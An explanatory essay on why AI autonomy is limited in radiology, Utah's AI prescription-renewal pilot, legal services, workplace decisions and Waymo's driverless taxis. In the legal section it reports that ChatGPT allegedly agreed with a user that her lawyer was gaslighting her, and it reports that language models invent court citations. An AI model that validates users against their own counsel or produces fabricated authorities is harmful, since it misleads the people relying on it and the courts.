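In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though Inside Story quotes him adding that it might take ten. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. Of 7,469 radiology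 jobs on offer in May 2026, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), yet it employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

Following Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm. American radiologists spend five or six years in residency, so a halt that year would have cut the supply of new ones from about 2021, while caseloads were rising. They grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025. But the economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke, separates the prediction from the advice, and the figures on jobs and pay refute only the advice. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

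Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Where AI speeds up reading, rising demand has used up the time saved. One company's software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of reports, and a Mayo Clinic tool saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). If AI cuts the time per scan by a tenth while the number of scans rises by a quarter, the workload grows by 12.5%.

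### How well AI reads scans

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

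Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. False alarms were about equally common, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers doesn't always help, because some would never have made the woman ill. So the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones that screening missed. In the final results, published in January 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that reading with AI is much worse than standard reading.

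A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show what AI can do alone. The saving wouldn't carry over to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. The trial began in 2021, so the software was about five years old when the final results appeared.

In Europe, AI is already allowed to read some scans alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 Danish patients. It identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays. At that sensitivity, however, it also referred most of the normal ones to a radiologist, and could have handled only 7.8% of all the X-rays alone. A hospital could automate more of the work if it accepted more missed abnormalities.

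A radiologist who works with AI is not always more accurate than the AI alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that it would usually be best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. This weakens the argument that requiring a human to sign off always makes care safer, although the radiologists had little experience with the tool.

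### From an accurate model to an unsupervised decision

A model that reads scans well in one hospital may read them badly in another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on new patients from the same systems but 0.82 at a third. This was partly because the model could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common in one of the two original systems than in the other. A hospital can guard against this by testing the model on its own past scans, which may take a few months. In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, Nong and colleagues found that 65% used predictive models, but only 61% of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients.

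The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has to clear most software that interprets scans. By mid-2025 its public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. The review typically takes around five months for a device similar to one already on sale, and often a year for a new kind of device. It protects patients from products that don't work as the company claims, but clearance covers only a stated use. For example, a company might get clearance for software that flags possible bleeding in the brain so that a radiologist looks at the scan sooner. That clearance doesn't cover using the software to diagnose the patient, and the hospital needs other products for tumours and fractures. This is partly why the number of cleared devices is a poor measure of how much of a radiologist's job AI could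 take over.

Decisions about payment follow clearance and can take longer. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let AI read alone would lose that money even if the FDA approved. In July 2026 Medicare's administrators proposed a separate payment category for clinical software, beginning with 21 billing codes, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The law firm sees a risk in paying for each use. Running the software once more costs almost nothing, so its seller would profit from having it used on as many people as possible, whether or not they benefited. Slow payment decisions protect public money from being spent on such unneeded use.

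Malpractice law compensates injured patients and gives doctors a reason to be careful. It fits AI poorly because it is unclear who is responsible when software misses a tumour and no doctor has looked. Courts settle such questions case by case over many years. In the meantime, AI can increase the legal risk for doctors who use it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to judge a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 50% sided against the radiologist when AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when AI had caught it. Radiologists who expect this from juries may follow the AI's warnings even when they believe the warnings are wrong.

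These rules all require a licensed person to sign. This guarantees that someone with years of training has taken responsibility and can lose their licence for carelessness. Software can't meet the requirement, however accurate it is, so only legislators and regulators can remove it, and they have no timetable for doing so.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an American device that photographs the eyes of people with diabetes and decides, without a doctor, whether they need to see an eye specialist. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it detected 87% of patients who had more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't. Its maker accepted liability for the results. A billing code for this kind of test took effect in January 2021, almost three years after the authorisation. This decision is unusually safe to automate because a false alarm leads only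 to an appointment with a specialist, and patients who get the all-clear return for another test a year later.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In radiology, most AI tools still only advise a doctor after years of trials. For prescribing, Utah gave permission first and is collecting the evidence afterwards. A 2024 state law lets officials suspend enforcement of particular rules for particular companies. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month contract, extendable once by up to a year, with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. Doctronic's AI may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

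The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the AI renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the label with records in Surescripts, a national prescription database, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also request a doctor at any time.

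The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs. Not all of the remaining 190 or so drugs are low-risk. They include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can be dangerous for people with certain other heart conditions.

Human checks are due to become lighter over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase and a doctor was approving every renewal, although some news reports described the AI as renewing prescriptions without human oversight.

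Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they would look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agrees | 655 |
| First doctor wants more information, second doctor approves | 43 |
| Neither doctor approves | 22 |
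| **AI refers the patient to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agrees with the referral | 193 |
| Doctor finds the referral overly cautious | 87 |

The doctors' rate of agreement with the AI's renewals is therefore 91% or 97%, depending on whether the second opinion counts. The choice could matter for later pilots, because Nolla Health, which joined Utah's programme in October, must reach 95% agreement before its human checks become lighter. Doctronic's contract lists agreement as a measure of performance but sets no minimum.

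Doctronic had told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, and one of its founders called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The pilot can't support the founder's claim, because the doctors who reviewed the AI's work were Doctronic's own and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might have had no way to notice. The state has begun an independent review.

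*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy from about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents. It rates the disagreements between the AI and doctors as at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But a doctor approved every renewal, so these findings are limited evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

Even without the doctors, the numbers would be too small to rule out rare harm. When nothing goes wrong in n independent cases, the true rate of harm could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

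3 / n

For 250 patients that is 1.2%, or one in 83. For the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it is 0.24%, or one in about 420. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, the first two phases would have a 54% chance of showing no cases, but a service with a million patients would harm 500 of them. So a doctor's check can be worth keeping even after a pilot with no serious harm, provided that doctors catch the errors.

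The main dispute is whether they do. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, gives the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash.

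The board describes how a renewal should work, but Doctronic answers that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions might be more thorough than the check they replace. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up the same comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), where it considered whether to require access to the patient's health record and asked how much information doctors normally have when they renew. The pilot can't settle the question because its measures include no comparison group of patients who renewed in the ordinary way.

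The state refused to suspend the pilot but set up a working group with the board. In October it announced three more pilots. One company's AI will draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and another's will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic's does. Nolla Health's AI will score acne from facial photographs and issue first-time prescriptions for creams, so it will choose a treatment rather than continue one. Two doctors will review every prescription at first. Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also joined the programme, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

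### Federal law and the bill to let AI prescribe

Utah can suspend only its own rules. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law also technically bars AI from handling prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots depend partly on the federal government continuing to hold back, which could change if a patient were badly hurt or a new administration took a different view. Utah also doesn't protect the companies from lawsuits. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, which gives patients someone to seek compensation from, though no court has tested the arrangement.

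The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in 2023 and again in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. Congress has not passed it. The bill is stricter than Utah's arrangement about FDA authorisation, which Doctronic operates without. But it is much looser about what an AI may prescribe, because it isn't limited to renewals or to a list of drugs and leaves such limits to the states and the FDA. It also doesn't specify who would pay for an AI's prescriptions or be liable for them.

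### What waiting costs patients

The trial evidence that delaying AI adoption harms patients is stronger for screening than for prescribing. At the rates in MASAI, screening 100,000 women without AI would detect about 140 fewer cancers than screening them with it. Some of those cancers would be harmless and others would be found at the next screening, but for some women the delay would mean worse treatment or death. However, women can get this benefit while a radiologist still reads every mammogram. MASAI is therefore a reason to adopt AI sooner, but a much weaker reason to stop requiring human sign-off.

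Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. If that share applies to the deaths, friction causes about 37,500 of them a year. An AI that renews prescriptions could prevent only a fraction of these, since Pavelle's "friction" includes people who can't afford the drugs. His company also profits if others believe the figure. The state reported in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most measurements of outcomes to later phases.

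The harm done by requiring a doctor depends on what care the patient can get without the AI. For someone with a regular doctor who reads the chart before each renewal, the AI may save a few days but remove a useful check. In all but five of Utah's counties, however, at least some areas have too few primary care physicians, and a few rural counties have none. A patient there who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may go without, and a fairly reliable AI could be much safer for that patient than waiting for an appointment. Utah could test this by offering AI renewals to a random half of the patients who ask for them, then comparing how many in each half keep taking their medicine and how many end up in hospital.

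## Legal services: licences, courts and liability

Most Americans sued over a debt have no lawyer. The nonprofit Upsolve, in a suit against New York's attorney general, estimated the share at over 90% and claimed that debt collectors win 70 to 90% of their cases in the state because the defendant never responds. A chatbot could help many of these people fill in the court's form. But with few exceptions, only licensed lawyers may give legal advice in the United States, and courts punish lawyers who file false material, whatever tool produced it.

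The licensing rule forbids the act of giving legal advice without a licence, so it can bar a chatbot however good its advice is. Under the courts' rule, a lawyer may use any AI system but is responsible for the result.

### What counts as practising law

States prohibit the "unauthorised practice of law". Judge Kaplan (2026) describes New York's rule in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*. Practising law there includes giving legal advice to a particular client, but not publishing general information. In 1967 the state's highest court allowed a self-help book on wills and estates with sample forms and instructions for completing them. The state can enforce the rule through civil suits, criminal charges and contempt proceedings. Applicants for a licence usually need a law degree, and they must pass three exams and show good character.

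A lawyer may use AI to draft documents because the lawyer decides what to use, signs the work and can lose their licence over it, so the client still gets advice from a licensed person. People may represent themselves without a licence. It is unsettled whether a company may offer a chatbot that advises members of the public. A chatbot that explains the deadline for debt claims in general terms resembles a legal self-help book. If it reads a user's court papers and recommends a particular defence, it does what New York reserves for lawyers, assuming that software can practise law.

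Licensing was once much looser. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that an 1842 New Hampshire law let every citizen over 21 practise law. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it, aiming to protect clients from incompetent "pretenders". Corporations later began competing with lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services. The rules therefore protect clients from bad advice and lawyers from competition, and people still argue about which purpose matters more.

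### Upsolve and DoNotPay

Upsolve's case doesn't involve AI, but it shows that a licensing rule can bar people who aren't lawyers from giving legal advice, even when the advice is good. New York publishes a one-page form that people can use to answer a debt claim. Upsolve wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to give free advice on which defences to tick, using a 12-page guide that experts had approved. It sued in 2022, arguing that the licensing rule violated its freedom of speech, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the rule against it.

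An appeals court reversed that order in September 2025, holding that the rule restricts speech but not on the basis of its content. The state therefore only has to show that the rule serves an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Kaplan dismissed the case on that basis in March 2026. He considered Upsolve's claim that its advice would be reliable "beside the point", because the rule has to work for everyone who might give such advice. Upsolve's volunteers may not apply its guide to an individual's case, although Upsolve may publish the whole guide online.

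On 30 March, the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has since appealed against the dismissal. Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, says the main question is whether the state needs evidence that the advice harms anyone. If Kaplan's reasoning stands, an AI company couldn't win permission in court by proving that its system is accurate, and would instead have to persuade whoever writes the licensing rules.

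The federal government's best-known action against a legal chatbot was about advertising. In September 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, charged that DoNotPay had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 in January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. A better product could meet that standard, but this would not give the company a licence to practise law.

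### Utah and Arizona loosen the rules

Two states have tried changing the licensing rules. In 2020 Utah's supreme court opened a "sandbox" in which approved organisations may provide legal services that the ordinary rules forbid, including services provided by software with little or no involvement by a lawyer. The sandbox is separate from the state's later programme for AI prescriptions. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021. An AI company can therefore own a firm there, but the firm still needs a lawyer responsible for compliance, and owning a firm doesn't license the company's software to give legal advice.

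By April 2025, researchers at Stanford Law School counted 136 approved firms in Arizona's programme, up from 19 in 2022, while Utah's sandbox had shrunk from 39 organisations to 11. Utah's court had by then narrowed its programme, which is due to run until August 2027, to focus on people whom lawyers don't already serve. Arizona's growth shows that investors want to own law firms, but it is weak evidence that clients would be safe with software alone. Utah's programme could test client safety directly, but with so few participants it will produce little data.

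### The suit against OpenAI and New York's chatbot bill

A lawsuit in Illinois may decide whether an AI company can practise law through its chatbot. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up her right to sue over it again. A year later her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen the case. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports the insurer's claim that she showed the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and that it agreed. The insurer says she then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to prepare at least 44 filings, one of which cited a case that doesn't exist.

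Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million, alleging interference with the settlement, abuse of the legal process and unlicensed practice of law. In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit. According to Realtid's *OpenAI slår ifrån sig*, the company argues that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use it as a tool. The case was still pending in October.

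Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help with legal work while describing it as a mere predictor of words. These claims are compatible, since a law book can also be useful without knowing anything. A harder problem for OpenAI is that ChatGPT allegedly responded to one woman's correspondence about one settlement, whereas a book gives every reader the same text. OpenAI's terms of use may not help it much either. *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (The Japan News, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the company prohibited using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, but that was after Dela Torre's first filings, and terms of use don't by themselves stop a model from answering.

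A ruling might still settle less than either side hopes. Nippon Life relied on Illinois's older law against individuals practising law without a licence. It did not use the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which seems to fit OpenAI better. If OpenAI wins, another plaintiff could try the 1917 law.

A more general proposal, New York's Senate Bill S7263, would stop chatbots from giving substantive advice that only licensed professionals may give, and would let users sue for damage caused by that advice, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026). Companies couldn't avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to an AI. The bill reached the Senate floor in March 2026, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June and records no vote since. A similar bill in Virginia didn't get past committee.

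In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, says she wants to hold chatbots to the same standard as a person who pretends to have a licence. But the bill also covers a chatbot that gives advice while openly identifying itself as software. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute objects in Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) that nobody would make libraries remove law books because readers might misuse them. His comparison works better for general information than for advice on one person's case.

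The bill combines a ban with liability. A chatbot can't get a licence as a human adviser can, so a company could comply fully only by making its chatbot refuse. But users could sue only for actual damages, plus costs and lawyers' fees if the violation was wilful, so advice that did no harm would give them little to sue over. Accuracy would therefore matter more under this bill than it did in Upsolve's case.

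### Invented citations and the lawyer who must check them

Courts have focused on responsibility because language models sometimes invent cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Between those dates, it grew by about five decisions a day.

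These figures don't show that models invent cases more often than before, because more people now use AI for legal work, judges have learned to look for fakes, and the database includes people without lawyers. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no false citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found false or unsupported material in 17 to 33% of answers even from leading specialised legal research tools. Newer tools may do better.

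Large firms make the same mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, admitted in April 2026 that a bankruptcy filing contained several AI-generated errors. In May a judge in San Francisco fined a supervising partner because a junior lawyer had filed invented citations. The federal appeals court for the western states said it punished the lawyers in *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche* for neglecting their duties, not for using AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026).

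California has written that approach into statute with Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI to the court, and a responsible lawyer must personally verify every citation, including those that came from a colleague. Firms share responsibility for violations, as Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026) explains. The law also forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to AI but doesn't define delegation, so courts will have to decide how much of their work lawyers can leave to AI. New York is considering a bill that would require a similar disclosure in appeals, along with a certificate that a person has checked the brief.

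Small error rates can justify the checking. If each citation independently has a probability e of being false, a brief with n citations contains at least one false citation with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n

If 1% of citations are wrong, a brief with 40 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. If better models cut the error rate to 0.1%, the chance is still 4%. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to verify each citation, checking the brief takes six hours and 40 minutes. If the whole brief used to take 30 hours, AI could make the work at most 4.5 times as fast, even if it did everything else instantly. The duty to check stays the same as models improve, so checking will eventually take more time than the remaining errors justify, unless legislators change the duty.

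### Wide use and little change in fees

Lawyers have adopted AI much faster than they have changed how they charge. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, and it is probably much higher now. Yet the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells legal AI, estimated in early 2026 that about 90% of clients' spending on law firms was still billed by the hour.

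Hourly billing gives firms little reason to pass on the benefit. At $500 an hour, a contract that takes 20 hours brings in $10,000. If AI cuts the time to 12 hours, the firm bills $4,000 less unless it raises its rate or finds other work for the lawyer. A fixed fee would let the firm keep the saving, at least until competitors cut their prices. There was also little early sign that firms were hiring less. A record 93% of Americans who finished law school in 2024 had jobs ten months later, though firms had made many of those offers before they used AI heavily.

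People without lawyers may be changing their behaviour more. Two studies that Kalish cites detected AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's launch. Detection software makes mistakes, and filing a document doesn't mean winning the case. Still, people who would otherwise ignore a debt claim can avoid losing automatically by filing any answer at all. But when someone has already settled, as Dela Torre had, more filings mean more costs for the courts and the other side. Changes in the rate of default judgments would therefore be better evidence of access to justice than the number of filings.

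### AI decisions about workers and other people

Legislators also restrict how organisations use AI to make decisions about people. On the day he signed the lawyers' bill, Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* sets out its rules on firing and discipline. Applied to a warehouse that uses software to score its workers, they work like this:

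| How the warehouse decides to fire someone | Result under the law |
|---|---|
| The software decides alone | Forbidden |
| The score is the main reason, and a manager confirms it from records or witnesses | Allowed, with written notice to the worker |
| The score is the main reason, but the manager can't confirm it | Forbidden |
| The score is a minor consideration | Allowed without these steps |

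The first row is a ban, which better software would not lift. The second makes a person responsible for checking. The law doesn't define when an employer relies "primarily" on a score, so many employers will probably claim that the score was a minor consideration. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* points out that the law is also narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring and promotion too.

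The European Union's AI Act mostly assigns responsibility. It classes many systems used in hiring, firing, lending, education and the courts as "high-risk". Companies may sell and use these systems, but providers must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must appoint competent people to oversee them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

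Until then, companies may use high-risk systems without meeting these duties, so the postponement removes an obstacle to deployment. But since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A European employer that wants to let software fire people without human involvement already faces a legal obstacle, even though the AI Act's duties are still a year or more away.

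## Driverless taxis: permission city by city

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It began as a Google research project in 2009. In October 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a project car with no steering wheel or pedals. It took five more years for people in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, to be able to pay for a ride without a driver, and almost six more for the service to reach 14 cities.

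| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | First passenger rides alone on public roads |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix |
| January 2023 | 1 million driverless miles in total |
| May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week |
| April 2025 | 250,000 paid rides a week |
| July 2025 | 100 million driverless miles |
| March 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week in about ten cities |
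| October 2026 | 300 million driverless miles |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 rides a week with about 4,000 cars |

Waymo's growth was fast once it began. Ashraf reports in *Alphabet’s Robotaxi Unit Waymo Announces Covering 100M Driverless Miles* that total mileage rose a hundredfold in two and a half years, and Oh of Sherwood News reports that weekly rides rose tenfold in less than two years. Then the official number of rides stalled. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, notes that Waymo claimed 500,000 rides a week in March 2026 and still only "over half a million" in November, although weekly mileage had risen by about half since the spring.

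The number of cities also makes the service look more widespread than it is. Bloomberg estimated that in September the fleet had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). The three largest fleets made up about 70% of the total.

### School buses, floods and roadworks

Permits explain little of the first delay. Arizona's governor allowed driverless cars in March 2018, but Waymo didn't offer driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020. Its engineers first had to make the cars handle situations that any one driver rarely meets.

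Waymo's cars still mishandle some of these situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with their red lights flashing. In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected water on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down, but kept going. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company then recalled 3,791 cars. In May it stopped all freeway rides because cars had entered closed construction zones.

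Waymo's cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If they handled 99.999% of them correctly, they would still get one wrong about every ten days. A fleet twice the size with the same error rate would get one wrong about every five days. A growing company therefore has to keep improving its software to prevent the number of incidents from rising.

### How many miles would prove that the cars are safe

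Deaths on the road are so rare per mile that a company needs an enormous amount of driving to show how its cars compare with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much, with the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for Utah's prescription pilot. If F is the human death rate per mile, the cars need n miles without a death, enough that a fleet as bad as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

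(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

At one death per 100 million miles, n is about 300 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet now drives about six million miles a week, so it would take 50 weeks to drive 300 million. Only a company that already has permission for a large fleet can collect this evidence, so regulators have to let the cars onto the road before they know how often the cars kill people.

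Waymo had passed 300 million miles by October 2026, according to Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. But the calculation assumes no deaths at all. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. National statistics count deaths whoever was to blame, so a strict comparison can't simply leave this one out. Each death raises the number of miles needed to show that the rate is at most one per 100 million:

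| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

The national rate also includes fast rural roads, where Waymo rarely drives and deaths are more common than in cities. A fair benchmark for city streets would be lower, so the cars would need more miles to show that they match it. Waymo has changed its software many times over those 300 million miles. If regulators wanted proof for each version, the present fleet would have to drive for almost another year after every major update.

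Showing that the cars are better than human drivers can be even harder. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', researchers would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At six million miles a week, that would take about 35 years.

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them sooner. A fleet needs to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it does no worse than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Most published comparisons therefore cover injuries and minor crashes, and their results may not apply to deaths.

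### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers have published the best-known comparisons. Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared the crashes that Waymo must report to the federal government with human crash rates from earlier research. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their results and those of a later extension to 56.7 million miles. In the extension, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Two independent comparisons come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, and from Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*.

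| Study | Waymo's driving | Compared with | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million miles | Human crash rates, adjusted for type of vehicle and road and for unreported crashes | 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 55% fewer that police recorded |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million miles | Insurance claims against human drivers in the same postal areas | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |
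| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Phoenix | Human drivers | 76% lower crash rate |
| Chen and Shladover | 1 million miles in San Francisco | Uber's human drivers in the same city | 9% fewer crashes of any kind |

The last result doesn't show a difference, because it rests on only 14 Waymo crashes and chance could easily produce a 9% gap. But the same study found that cars from Cruise, a rival that belonged to General Motors, crashed about four times as often per mile as Uber's drivers.

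The main weakness of the comparison is the data on human drivers' crashes. Waymo has to report even light contact, but people often don't report a scraped bumper. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of human crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported. Researchers can correct for this, but too large a correction makes Waymo look better than it is. According to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, the insurance institute's researchers acknowledged that different reporting rules make the two crash rates hard to compare. Claims data avoid some of this problem, although people may be less willing to claim against a car whose cameras recorded the crash.

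Waymo would still have an advantage on injuries if it were compared only with sober drivers. The human average includes drunk drivers, and alcohol is a factor in about 41% of fatal crashes, so a car that is safer than the average driver may be no safer than a sober one. But even if excluding drunk drivers lowered the human injury rate by 41%, an 80% reduction would become 66%.

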